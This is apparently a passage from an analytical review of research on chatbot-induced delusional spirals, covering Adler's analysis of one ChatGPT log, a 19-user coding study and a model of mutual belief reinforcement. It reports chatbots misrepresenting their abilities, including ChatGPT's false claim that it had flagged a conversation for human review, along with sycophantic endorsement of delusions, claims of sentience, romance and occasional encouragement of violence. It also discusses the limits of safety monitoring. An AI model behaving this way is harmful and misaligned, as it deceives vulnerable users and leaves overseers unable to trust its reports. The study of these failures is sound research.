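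The closest available evidence about error rates comes from the later Stanford-led study of 19 users' logs. The website Is My AI Alive applies that study's codes to transcripts people paste in, and its methods page, *How the Analysis Works*, summarises the study's validation. The study's automated coder matched the majority of human annotators on 77.9% of labels, with a kappa of 0.566, which is moderate agreement. Agreement between the human annotators was only 0.167 on whether the chatbot was ascribing grand significance to the user or their ideas, which is probably the code nearest to Adler's "uniqueness". If people can hardly agree on this, it isn't clear what a classifier's 90% should be compared with.

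The validation would also have to measure more than accuracy. If 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed unwavering agreement, a useless classifier that answered yes every time would be 85% accurate but have a kappa of zero. Publishing the results for all 53 questions would also help. If the classifier answered no to most of them on the same messages, readers could be more confident that it wasn't just answering yes to everything. The full results would also show whether Adler's two categories stood out or were just the two highest of many.

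Checking the classifier directly would take fairly little work. ChatGPT's replies averaged about 200 words, so a sample of 200 replies would be about 40,000 words, which someone can read in under three hours. Two people could label the sample without seeing the classifier's answers, and comparing their labels with those answers would show how often the classifier was wrong on this log.

Even without that check, Adler's broad conclusion is probably right. The newspaper's reporters and experts found the same heavy praise by reading, and the replies reproduced in the lawsuit contain a lot of it. The classifiers add evidence that the striking excerpts were not rare within the sample. The precise figures are much less certain, and whether 85% is unusual depends on the rate in ordinary conversations.

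### Checking ChatGPT's claims about itself

Adler's most solid finding, which didn't require a classifier, concerns ChatGPT's claims that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. After Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI had to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review. When Brooks, who was sceptical, asked for proof, ChatGPT claimed that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also raised one manually. He asked for a status update a few hours later, and it told him that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

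The log shows that ChatGPT made these claims but not whether they were true, because an exported conversation contains no record of OpenAI's moderation systems. Adler knew those systems from his time at the company and thought ChatGPT had no such ability, but he told Nolan that it was "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature since he left. He emailed the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and has no access to information about whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

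OpenAI had some interest in answering that its chatbot had invented the safety report. That was embarrassing to admit, but it would have been worse to admit that the report was real and nobody had acted on it. The answer is more credible because Adler knew the systems and had no reason to protect the company.

ChatGPT could not see automatic flags, but they might still have existed, so its claim that distress sets off a flag could in principle have been correct by chance. Later reporting makes that unlikely. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries wrote in The New York Times, in a passage excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), that OpenAI's investigations team was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company did not yet scan chats for signs that users were distressed or might harm themselves.

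ChatGPT behaved here much as it had during the spiral. When Brooks asked for evidence, it responded with more specific claims of the same kind, as it had when he wanted proof that the mathematics worked. The subject was now complaints procedures, not codebreaking, and Brooks no longer believed in the discovery, but ChatGPT was still telling him that it had done what he wanted. This makes it harder to explain the whole spiral as role play about a scientific breakthrough, because Brooks had firmly ended that story by then.

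The false reports could also have done practical harm, since a user who thinks OpenAI is already investigating has less reason to contact it. Adler points to another distressed user, who died in April 2025 after provoking police. That man believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, which cannot pass them on.

Brooks did contact OpenAI himself, and Adler also analysed their emails, which are not part of the chat log. Brooks wrote to the support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" and offered the full transcripts. After an automated screening message, OpenAI sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. OpenAI then explained that chatbots can hallucinate, or produce false statements, and encouraged him to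 give bad replies a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI again did not engage with the details.

### Adler's recommendations and OpenAI's response

Adler's first recommendation is that a chatbot should describe its abilities honestly. He suggests giving it an up-to-date list of its features, regularly testing what it claims about itself, and adding honesty about its abilities to the principles that govern its behaviour. This proposal follows more directly from the log than his others because ChatGPT made a specific false claim, OpenAI knew the right answer, and a tester could ask any later model the same question.

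Adler also wants companies to staff their support teams properly. He sympathizes with OpenAI, which he says gets an enormous number of questions and has many support staff who are not equipped to handle users in crisis. One customer's emails show that a detailed report of psychological harm could reach a human-run channel three times without getting a relevant answer, though they can't show how often the team fails.

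A third proposal is to nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. Nolan notes that OpenAI has acknowledged its safety features can degrade during longer chats. That is a better argument for the nudge than anything in Brooks's log, which contains no trial of it. Brooks might also have ignored a nudge. A new session would also help less if ChatGPT carried the story over through its memory of earlier chats, as Toner warned.

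Adler wants companies to use the safety tools they already have. "If someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools they built," Landymore quotes him as writing, "the concerning signs were there." Adler ran the classifiers himself, after the event, so the statement at the start of his post that OpenAI's safety tooling "repeatedly flags" the messages does not show that OpenAI received warnings in May and ignored them. He argues that OpenAI could have run the classifiers at the time, and he told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

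In the statement that Nolan published, OpenAI didn't dispute Adler's percentages. A spokesperson said that the conversations took place with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, citing referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards for sensitive topics and prompts to take a break during long sessions. The point about versions is fair, since Adler's percentages describe the ChatGPT that Brooks used in May 2025 and can't show how a later model would behave. But it doesn't address the criticism that nobody was measuring the behaviour, which is about OpenAI's monitoring rather than a particular model.

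### From one log to all of ChatGPT's traffic

Adler knew that Brooks's log was harmful before he tested it. A monitoring system would have to find such logs among those of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom are fine. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users (0.07%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Pulitzer Center. This is only a rough guide to how rare delusional spirals are, because OpenAI cautioned that the estimate might change significantly, and because it counts users with possible signs of illness regardless of what the chatbot did.

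When a problem is this rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the 560,000 users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so only one flag in 17 would be right. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, about six in ten flags would still be wrong. A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a suggestion to take a break, but it does much more if it lets a stranger read the user's private messages.

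A monitoring system could do better by looking at many messages together, for example by raising an alarm only when the classifier has flagged 80 of the chatbot's last 100 replies. A single effusive compliment would not trigger the alarm, but a spiral like Brooks's probably would. At his average pace, 100 replies took about six hours, so the alarm could have come within the first day or two if the flattery was already frequent by then. Phang and colleagues found some evidence that such a rule would flag a limited number of people. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most of the behaviours they tested were rare or absent for most users, and a small minority accounted for a disproportionate share. However, these were emotional behaviours, such as seeking support. Excessive agreement may be far more widespread, in which case the rule would raise alarms across the platform.

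OpenAI's study of live traffic covered only English and used the first set of classifiers, in a cheaper form that judged each conversation in one go. Phang and colleagues never ran the second set on live traffic, partly because it had so many classifiers and no filter to skip irrelevant conversations. So if Adler's categories do come from that set, OpenAI had the tools in March 2025 but had not shown that they would work across its whole service. This weakens the claim that the company could simply have switched them on. It doesn't excuse the lack of any monitoring for distress, because OpenAI could have started with a random sample of conversations, or with the few people who were chatting for 14 hours a day.

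The original study's privacy protections also make it harder to help individual users. The classifiers ran automatically and passed on only category labels, so no employee read the conversations. Those labels are enough to measure how common a behaviour is, but to help a particular user, the system has to act on that person's chat. It could do so without a human reader, for instance by changing how the chatbot responds. Stanford's summary of the study of 19 users' logs raises the alternative of having crisis responders review flagged chats. It notes that many participants went through repeated crises while messaging the chatbot, which suggests that giving people a crisis line's phone number may not be effective.

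Detection can also come too late. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who believed that OpenAI had murdered a conscious entity inside its software. When he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood", its first replies appeared to encourage him. Its safety filters eventually activated, and ChatGPT urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

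## Nineteen users' logs coded message by message

Moore and colleagues ran classifiers on every message in 19 logs and checked some of the results by hand, whereas Adler tested a sample from one log. The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They released the study as a preprint in March 2026, and it later appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

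### The 19 users

The researchers' survey sought volunteers for a study of how chatbots interact with users and whether chatbots sometimes cause unintended harm. Every question was optional, and only four participants (three men and one woman, aged between 30 and 55) gave their age and gender. The Human Line Project did not pass on these details about its members.

The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, logs that were hard to parse, such as image files, and logs that did not appear to show delusions. They don't say how many logs the last rule removed. That rule is sensible for a study of delusional spirals, but it means the presence of delusions in the sample is not a finding. It also excluded people who felt harmed by a chatbot but never became delusional, who would have been a useful comparison group. If their chatbots flattered them just as much, flattery alone could not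 explain the delusions.

Nine of the logs involve pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involve discussions of AI sentience. Six contain rituals, such as a special greeting meant to confirm the chatbot's identity. Four users believed they had supernatural powers, three felt watched, and two felt they had to report their discoveries to the authorities, as Brooks did.

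Many of the conversations began with ordinary requests. One user asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love after it produced love letters. A third relied on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. These accounts come from the researchers' own reading of the logs and are the study's only description of how individual spirals began. The statistics combine messages from each whole log, so they don't show when the conversations escalated.

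The logs vary widely in size. The largest has 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the two largest together have 48%. The five logs that consist of a single conversation together have less than 1%. To stop a few heavy users from dominating the results, the researchers mostly calculate a rate for each user and then average the 19 rates, so a log of 125 messages counts as much as the largest one.

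For most behaviours, averaging across users instead of pooling all messages makes little difference. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the average user's messages, while Mehta and colleagues, who pooled the messages, got 15.3%. The big exception is romantic interest, which chatbots expressed in 9.1% of their messages to the average user but in about 21.5% of all chatbot messages, because it was concentrated in some of the largest logs.

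Some logs are exports of an entire account, in one case spanning 1,006 days, and presumably include a lot of ordinary use, while others contain only the conversation that went wrong. The 15.5% figure is an average over both kinds, so it does not measure how delusional the users were at the height of their spirals.

Of the messages whose model the researchers could identify, 81% were exchanged with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. Harrison Dupré notes in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, which was notoriously sycophantic. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but only one of the 19 users chatted mainly with it, and Moore and colleagues say they have too little data to compare the two models.

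### How the researchers labelled the messages

Five of the researchers began by reading samples from all the logs, along with the complete text of the three logs they had at the time. They listed recurring behaviours and added symptoms from psychiatric questionnaires and diagnostic manuals, with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team. This produced 53 candidate codes, each a defined behaviour that an annotator could mark as present or absent. Over three rounds, they labelled sample messages themselves, had a language model label the same messages, and rewrote the codes where the labels differed. They kept the codes for behaviours that were worrying or common. Of the final 28 codes, 18 apply to chatbot messages and 10 to user messages.

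The researchers designed the codes around these logs, so the codes should be expected to fit them. None of the 28 codes covers a user asking for a reality check or a chatbot telling the user that the belief is false. The study therefore can't show whether other users asked for reassurance as often as Brooks did, or how often their chatbots disagreed with them.

Each code has a written definition and up to 12 examples of messages that do or do not fit. For "grand significance", the chatbot must explicitly claim that the user or the ideas in the chat have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. Ordinary compliments and statements that an idea is useful or novel don't count, but the boundary is hard to draw. In their results, the researchers illustrate the code with a chatbot saying that the user's idea is the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP", which sounds more like a claim about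 usefulness than about cosmic importance.

The researchers then used Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, to apply the codes. For each message and each relevant code, Gemini received the definition, the message and the three messages before it. It had to give a reason, quote the relevant words and score the match from 0 to 10. A message counted as positive for a code if it scored at least seven. The threshold was nine for the codes about harm and a few others, because the researchers particularly wanted to avoid wrong flags for those. With 18 codes for each chatbot message and ten for each user message, this required more than five million judgements, too many to make by hand.

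Three earlier messages are often too few to tell whether someone is serious. The definition of delusional thinking excludes fiction, but a role-play that began 50 messages earlier can look sincere to a model given only the last three. Moore and colleagues say they needed many rounds of revision to get the model to separate role-play from what users meant sincerely. The code for romantic interest deliberately includes role-play between the user and the chatbot, so it covers erotic games as well as sincere declarations of love.

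### Checking the labels by hand

To test Gemini, seven of the researchers labelled 560 messages, 20 for each code. Half were messages that Gemini had flagged for the code and half were random. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

Gemini matched the majority 77.9% of the time, but two annotators guessing at random, and saying yes as often as Gemini and the majority did, would have matched about 49% of the time. Its kappa of .566 means it got a little over halfway from that chance level to perfect agreement. The human annotators' agreement was .613 on a similar measure, so Gemini did almost as well as could be expected given how much people disagree. The annotators had all co-written the study and knew the codes well, so outsiders would probably have agreed less.

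Nearly all of Gemini's mistakes were false positives. It flagged 116 messages that the human majority rejected and missed only eight that the majority accepted. The 280 random messages best show how this affects the published rates, because they were not chosen for being flagged. Gemini found the behaviour in 49 of them, while the human majority found it in 25. On average across all the codes, the study may therefore report about twice as much of each behaviour as people would have found, but ten random messages per code are far too few to correct any single rate.

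The counts show another sign of noise. The code for treating the chatbot as a person is meant to include every message in which the user implies that it has feelings or is conscious, and those messages also have their own, narrower code. The personhood code should therefore have at least as many messages, but Gemini flagged 35,382 for personhood and 38,029 for the narrower code. The difference might come from the personhood code's few extra exclusions, such as playful metaphors, or from Gemini applying the same words differently in different prompts.

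Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics, or to pick out messages for people to check.

### How often each behaviour occurred

The table gives the average rate across users for eight of the codes. The third column shows how many of the messages Gemini flagged in the hand check were also marked positive by a majority of the human coders.

| Behaviour | Average rate | Flags confirmed by people | Kappa, Gemini and people | Kappa among people |
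|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | .500 | .538 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | .237 | .167 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | .250 | .384 |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 | .355 | .739 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 | .490 | .600 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | .886 | .792 |
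| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | .898 | .600 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | .400 | .529 |

The rate for claims of sentience, one chatbot message in five, is the most trustworthy of the larger figures, because people confirmed nearly every flag and agreed with each other. The code covers any message in which the chatbot attributes emotions or intentions to itself, including "I love you" and "I wanted this to happen", so the rate is higher than the share of messages in which a chatbot said it was conscious.

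The rate for grand significance has much weaker support. People confirmed only four of Gemini's 13 flags, and no message got a yes from all three annotators. If four in 13 were the true proportion of correct flags, the real rate would be about 12% instead of 37.5%. With so few messages, though, the proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 61%, which would put the real rate between about 3% and 23%. Even at 3%, someone who received 10,000 replies would have read 300 that claimed grand significance.

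Moore and colleagues give two different kappas for the code that marks a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities. Their discussion of limitations puts agreement between Gemini and people at .08, which is barely better than chance, while their results for each code put it at .250. Both are too low to support the reported rate of 36.7%. ChatGPT misrepresented its abilities when it told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, so it would be useful to know how common such claims are. The definition may be part of the problem. It excludes claims that have no concrete meaning, such as a chatbot saying it has received the user's "entire core download". In another message, a chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the earth. Two of the three annotators decided that this didn't count as misrepresentation, but the researchers later thought it probably should have.

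Affirmation is much more common than reflective summaries in Moore and colleagues' own counts, although they call reflective summaries the most common form of sycophancy. People confirmed only three of the nine summaries that Gemini flagged. The researchers suggest that language models may be better than people at recognising a summary. That is possible, but then the human majority is a poor standard for judging this code, and the study has no other.

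The preprint's introduction reports some form of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but the caption to the relevant chart gives more than 70%. The lower figure is safer to quote because Moore and colleagues also use it on the project's web page, which carries the citation for the conference version. Affirmation alone accounts for 65%, so the other behaviours add fairly little to the total. The affirmation code includes emotional reassurance and a supportive tone, even when the chatbot offers no praise. The overall figure therefore largely measures how often the chatbots were encouraging, which is a much milder charge than Adler's "unwavering agreement".

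The researchers state that more than 45% of messages "show signs of delusions", which Harrison Dupré understandably reports as nearly half of all messages containing delusional ideas. But the category also includes mystical themes such as resonance and awakening, and questions to the chatbot such as "Do you feel angry?", which someone could easily ask without being deluded. Gemini coded only 15.5% of user messages and 29.4% of chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion.

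Those two rates don't establish that the chatbots were more delusional than the users. The chatbots produced more messages that endorsed delusions, but chatbot messages also tend to be much longer. In Brooks's log, ChatGPT wrote more than ten times as many words as he did. A longer message has more room for a delusional sentence, and one such sentence is enough for the whole message to count. The rates also don't show who was influencing whom, which Mehta and colleagues later tried to estimate from the order of the messages.

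Moore and colleagues say that their inventory describes what happened in these logs and can't be used to tell delusional chats from others. Several of the behaviours also occur in harmless conversations, but the study includes none, so it doesn't measure how often.

### Romance, sentience and long conversations

The preprint states in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. The lower figure probably counts only users with at least five messages that Gemini flagged as romantic, since exactly 15 users meet that threshold, while the higher one presumably includes anyone with even one. In the hand check, people rejected three of the 12 messages that Gemini flagged for this code, so one or two flags are poor evidence that someone had feelings for a chatbot. The figure of 15 is therefore better, and the project page's policy recommendations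 use it.

The researchers report that when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These figures are odds ratios, which are much larger than ratios of probabilities when the behaviour is common. Applying the researchers' method to the published counts gives a baseline chance of about 52% that the chatbot will send a romantic message within any three messages. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that chance to about 89%. For sentience, the equivalent rise is from about 56% to about 83%.

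These increases are still substantial, but the method of comparison explains part of them. The baseline combines messages from all the users, including those who never flirted with a chatbot, so part of the increase arises because romantic messages are more common in romantic conversations. The link with sentience also comes partly from the definitions, because a chatbot message saying "I love you" gets both labels.

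The study's most quoted result about engagement is that conversations continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. For claims of sentience, the text gives an increase of more than 50%, but a chart caption groups them with the behaviours that double the length. Moore told Harrison Dupré that conversations after either kind of message "tended to be about twice as long".

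The researchers got these results from a separate regression for each code. For every message, they counted how many messages were left in the conversation and worked out how far through the conversation the message came, as a fraction from 0 to 1. They then fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction completed) + error.

The reported ratio is e raised to the power of β₁. If the ratio is 2, then on average twice as many messages follow a message with the code as follow one without it at the same relative position.

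The fraction completed depends on the conversation's final length, so at any given fraction, the number of messages remaining depends entirely on that length. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, while halfway through one of 100, only 50 do. The regression therefore mostly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations. If romance was common in long conversations for some other reason, the regression would give a large ratio even if a romantic message had no effect on what the user did next.

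Romance and long conversations likely go together for several reasons. People who are lonely or infatuated may both write romantic messages and keep talking. Romance may also take time to develop, so that only conversations that were already going to be long reach it. Differences between users matter too, since a handful of people with very large logs contributed much of the romance. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because messages from the same person resemble each other, but this doesn't remove the differences between people from the ratio itself.

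A stronger analysis would take conversations by the same user that had all reached, say, message 100, and compare how much longer they continued if they had just turned romantic than if they had not. That would avoid using the final length to define the comparison, although the user's mood that day could still explain the result. Showing that the chatbot's romantic messages keep people talking would require varying its behaviour at random, which would be hard to justify with vulnerable users.

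Moore and colleagues are inconsistent about whether these topics cause longer conversations. Their abstract correctly says that the topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", but in the conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". Harrison Dupré's article likewise says that claims of sentience and intimacy were found to double engagement.

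The researchers recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. Their main reason is that, in their reading of the logs, users often came to believe the chatbot was conscious before they developed other delusions, such as having made fantastical discoveries with its help. They acknowledge that such messages have harmless uses in fiction, but point out that one participant started by writing fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A company could reasonably adopt the rule without proof that romance lengthens conversations. It is unknown how many spirals the rule would prevent, and it would do little for someone like Brooks, whose delusion was about mathematics.

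### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The researchers checked the codes for users' suicidal and violent messages more carefully than any others. Two of them read every message that Gemini had flagged with these codes and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. In the 20-message hand check, people had confirmed eight of the ten messages flagged as violent, so that check considerably overstated how often Gemini's violence flags were correct. The totals leave out anything Gemini missed, such as a euphemism for suicide.

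Moore and colleagues then looked at what the chatbot did within the next three messages, which usually include two of its replies. They calculated the reported percentages with a formula that adds two imaginary cases to each total, which steadies estimates based on few messages. Removing those two cases gives whole numbers of cases.

| Chatbot's behaviour within three messages | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
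|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 47 (reported as 66.2%) | 50 (59.6%) |
| Discouraged the harm | 40 (56.4%) | 14 (16.7%) |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 7 (9.9%) | 28 (33.3%) |

A single reply can count in more than one row. Acknowledging someone's feelings is not a failure, and the researchers cite clinical evidence that talking about suicidal or violent thoughts can help. The worrying figures are the low rate of discouragement after violent messages and the high rate of encouragement.

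One passage in the preprint also gives the rate at which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence as 17%, but the preprint's introduction and chart and the project page all give 33.3%. The 17% is probably a slip, as it seems to be the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence (14 out of 82).

Each figure describes very few people. Only three of the 19 users sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more of the violent ones. A chatbot's behaviour in one or two conversations could account for much of the violence column. Even if the 82 cases were independent, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of encouragement would run from roughly 24% to 45%.

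The labels on the replies are also less reliable than those on the users' messages, because the researchers don't report checking them all by hand. In the small hand check, people confirmed only three of the ten messages that Gemini flagged as facilitating violence. At that rate, only about eight of the 28 cases here would be correct. The true share is probably higher, since a flag is more likely to be right when the user has just threatened someone. But people also confirmed only three of ten flags for discouraging violence, and one of the disputed messages was a plea to put down a knife that seems to have been about self-harm. The researchers could have settled this by reading the replies to the 82 messages, a small job next to the rest of the study.

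Across all the logs, Gemini flagged 690 chatbot messages that discouraged violence and 179 that facilitated it. Discouragement was almost four times as common as facilitation overall, but only half as common immediately after an explicit threat. If the labels are roughly right, most of the discouragement came when the user had not just said anything clearly violent, and the chatbots did worse when it mattered most. There were too few users to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to look at more logs.

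One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to burn them, do it with her beside him. Moore told Harrison Dupré that such conversations were "edge cases" among the participants but "obviously concerning".

### Several studies, one set of logs

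The later university studies share donors and message labels. Mehta and colleagues report 27,677 user messages and 59,822 chatbot messages that endorse delusions, and Moore and colleagues report the same two counts, so both studies rely on Gemini's labels. If Gemini labeled role-play as sincere belief, both studies contain that error.

Moore and colleagues reused only part of this method in *DelusionEval*. They kept 16 of the codes, the wording of the prompts and the cut-off scores, but used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of Gemini. They quote the original study's agreement figures, which measured how well Gemini agreed with people and so are not evidence about GPT-5.1.

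Interviews add a different kind of evidence, though possibly from some of the same people. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine users for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Moore and colleagues say many of their own participants took part in this work and gave accounts that corroborate their logs.

Etienne Brisson told Harrison Dupré that the findings are consistent with the 350 cases submitted to the Human Line Project. His opinion is useful because his group has seen far more cases than the researchers have, but the group also supplied many of the logs. Some of the participants have also appeared in prominent news stories, so the same person may be represented in a newspaper case, an interview and a percentage.

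## Measuring whether user or chatbot drives the escalation

Mehta and colleagues used the order of the messages in the 19 logs to estimate whether one side's delusional messages led to the other's. Their later revision of the analysis more than doubled one of the main estimates.

### Loop or echo

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that colleagues seem to be leaving them out. The chatbot sycophantically treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a well-informed outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply builds on the firmer statement, so it is likely to be firmer too. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop "bidirectional belief amplification".

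The alternative is that the user's delusion grows from other causes, such as an emerging illness, and the chatbot only echoes it. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films, radio and television into their delusions. They describe "AI psychosis" as "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology".

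A transcript would look much the same whether the user or the chatbot drove the escalation. An agreeable chatbot will endorse a growing delusion whether or not the endorsement has any effect, so finding hundreds of endorsements doesn't favour either explanation.

Dohnány and colleagues compare the loop to folie à deux, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. It can be just as hard to tell who drives the delusion in human cases. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, a case report, lists the historical subtypes. In one, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to a healthy companion, who recovers once the two separate. In another, two close companions who are both predisposed to psychosis develop it at the same time. Separating the pair may not reveal which subtype they have. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*,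 a review of cases reported between 1993 and 2005, found that separation was often not enough to cure the second person, who could also be highly vulnerable or seriously ill already.

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs of its own and no ready-made delusion to pass on. They think the user and chatbot build the delusion together.

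Dohnány and colleagues also simulated the loop. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played users with different levels of paranoia. Another played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each of the 300 conversations lasted ten turns and began with a user whose team had gone to lunch without them. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. After allowing for each side's own earlier ratings, the chatbot's rating predicted the user's next rating (coefficient 0.374), and the user's rating predicted the chatbot's (0.450).

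This shows that the loop can run between two copies of a language model. As Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, it is weak evidence about people, because the simulated user, unlike the users in real logs, was also a program that continues the text it receives in the same vein.

### The statistical model

Mehta and colleagues started from Gemini's label for each message, delusional or not. In their statistical model, every delusional message adds to a hidden quantity, the accumulated influence, which fades with each turn. The greater the accumulated influence, the more likely the next message is to be delusional. Each side can influence the other and itself, which gives four pathways:

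- **Chatbot to user (CH):** the chatbot's delusional messages make the user's later messages more likely to be delusional. Mehta and colleagues call this belief reinforcement.
- **User to chatbot (HC):** the chatbot takes up the user's delusion, which they call belief mirroring.
- **User to user (HH):** people tend to stick to a belief once they have put it into words, which they call belief entrenchment.
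- **Chatbot to chatbot (CC):** the chatbot tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, which they call self-consistency maintenance.

The appendix to the paper gives one equation for the user's messages and one for the chatbot's. Within a single conversation, they are

$$\eta_{H,t,j} = \alpha_{H,j} + \beta_{CH,j}\,z_{CH,t,j} + \beta_{HH,j}\,z_{HH,t,j}$$

$$\eta_{C,t,j} = \alpha_{C,j} + \beta_{HC,j}\,z_{HC,t,j} + \beta_{CC,j}\,z_{CC,t,j}$$

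and the accumulated influence along any pathway $m$ follows

$$z_{m,t,j} = e^{-\lambda_m}\,(z_{m,t-1,j} + u_{m,t,j})$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $H$ is the human user and $C$ is the chatbot. In a pair of letters, the first is the source of the influence and the second is its target.
- $j$ is the participant, and $t$ numbers the messages of the target speaker only.
- $\eta$ is the log-odds that message $t$ is delusional, meaning the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability.
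- $\alpha$ is the baseline, the log-odds when no earlier delusional message has any influence.
- $z$ is the accumulated influence, which starts at zero in every conversation.
- $\beta$ is the strength of a pathway, the amount that one unit of $z$ adds to the log-odds.
- $u$ is the new input. Between speakers, it is the number of delusional messages the source has sent since the target's previous message. For self-influence, it is 1 if the speaker's own previous message was delusional and 0 if not.
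- $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. The half-life, $\ln(2)/\lambda$, is the number of the target's turns in which an influence halves.

The baselines and strengths vary from one participant to another, and the published strengths are averages. The decay rates are the same for everyone.

### Testing the echo account

To test the echo account, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second version of the statistical model in which chatbots can mirror users and users can build on their own earlier messages, but nothing a chatbot writes affects the user. This version fitted the logs worse, with a chi-squared statistic for the difference of 2988.49. The test had three degrees of freedom, one each for the missing chatbot-to-user pathway's average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate. Chance alone would produce a value above about 16 only once in a thousand times.

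The statistic is so large partly because there are 180,921 user messages. On average, the full model gave each message's actual label a probability about 0.8% higher, such as 0.706 instead of 0.700. The chatbot's recent messages therefore add some information about what the user will write next, but on average not much.

### A worked example

The table gives the revised estimates for three of the pathways, then shows how much a single delusional message multiplies the odds of a delusional message at the target's next three turns.

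| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.52 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | about 2.5 | 2.58 | 2.05 | 1.72 |

A strength of 5.68 multiplies the odds by 3.5 at the first reply, because the equation applies a full turn of decay before then. With a half-life of 0.46 turns, only 22% of the influence is left, so the log-odds rise by 5.68 × 0.22, or about 1.26. Without that decay, the same strength would multiply the odds by almost 300. For a message from the chatbot to the user, the strength is 1.25 and 42.5% is left, so the log-odds rise by 1.25 × 0.425, or about 0.53, which multiplies the odds by 1.7.

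An earlier version of the paper put the baseline chance that a message is delusional at about 7% for the chatbot and 5% for the user. From those baselines, one delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional to about 21%, while one from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional to about 9%.

The user's influence starts higher but fades faster. The two are equal when

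$$5.68 \times 2^{-t/0.46} = 1.25 \times 2^{-t/0.81}$$

which gives $t$ = 2.3 turns. By the third turn, the chatbot's message has more influence on the user than the user's message has on the chatbot. Neither has much left by then, though, since the odds are only 10% and 6% above the baseline. Added up over all later turns, the user's message still contributes more, at 1.62 units of log-odds against 0.92.

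The larger difference is in the chatbot's influence on itself. A quarter of that influence remains five turns after a delusional reply, so the effects of successive delusional replies add up. An unbroken run of them would eventually add about 3.9 to the log-odds of another, raising its probability from 7% to about 80%, even if the user had stopped writing anything delusional. The same run would raise the probability of a delusional message from the user only from 5% to about 12%, not counting the influence of the user's own earlier messages.

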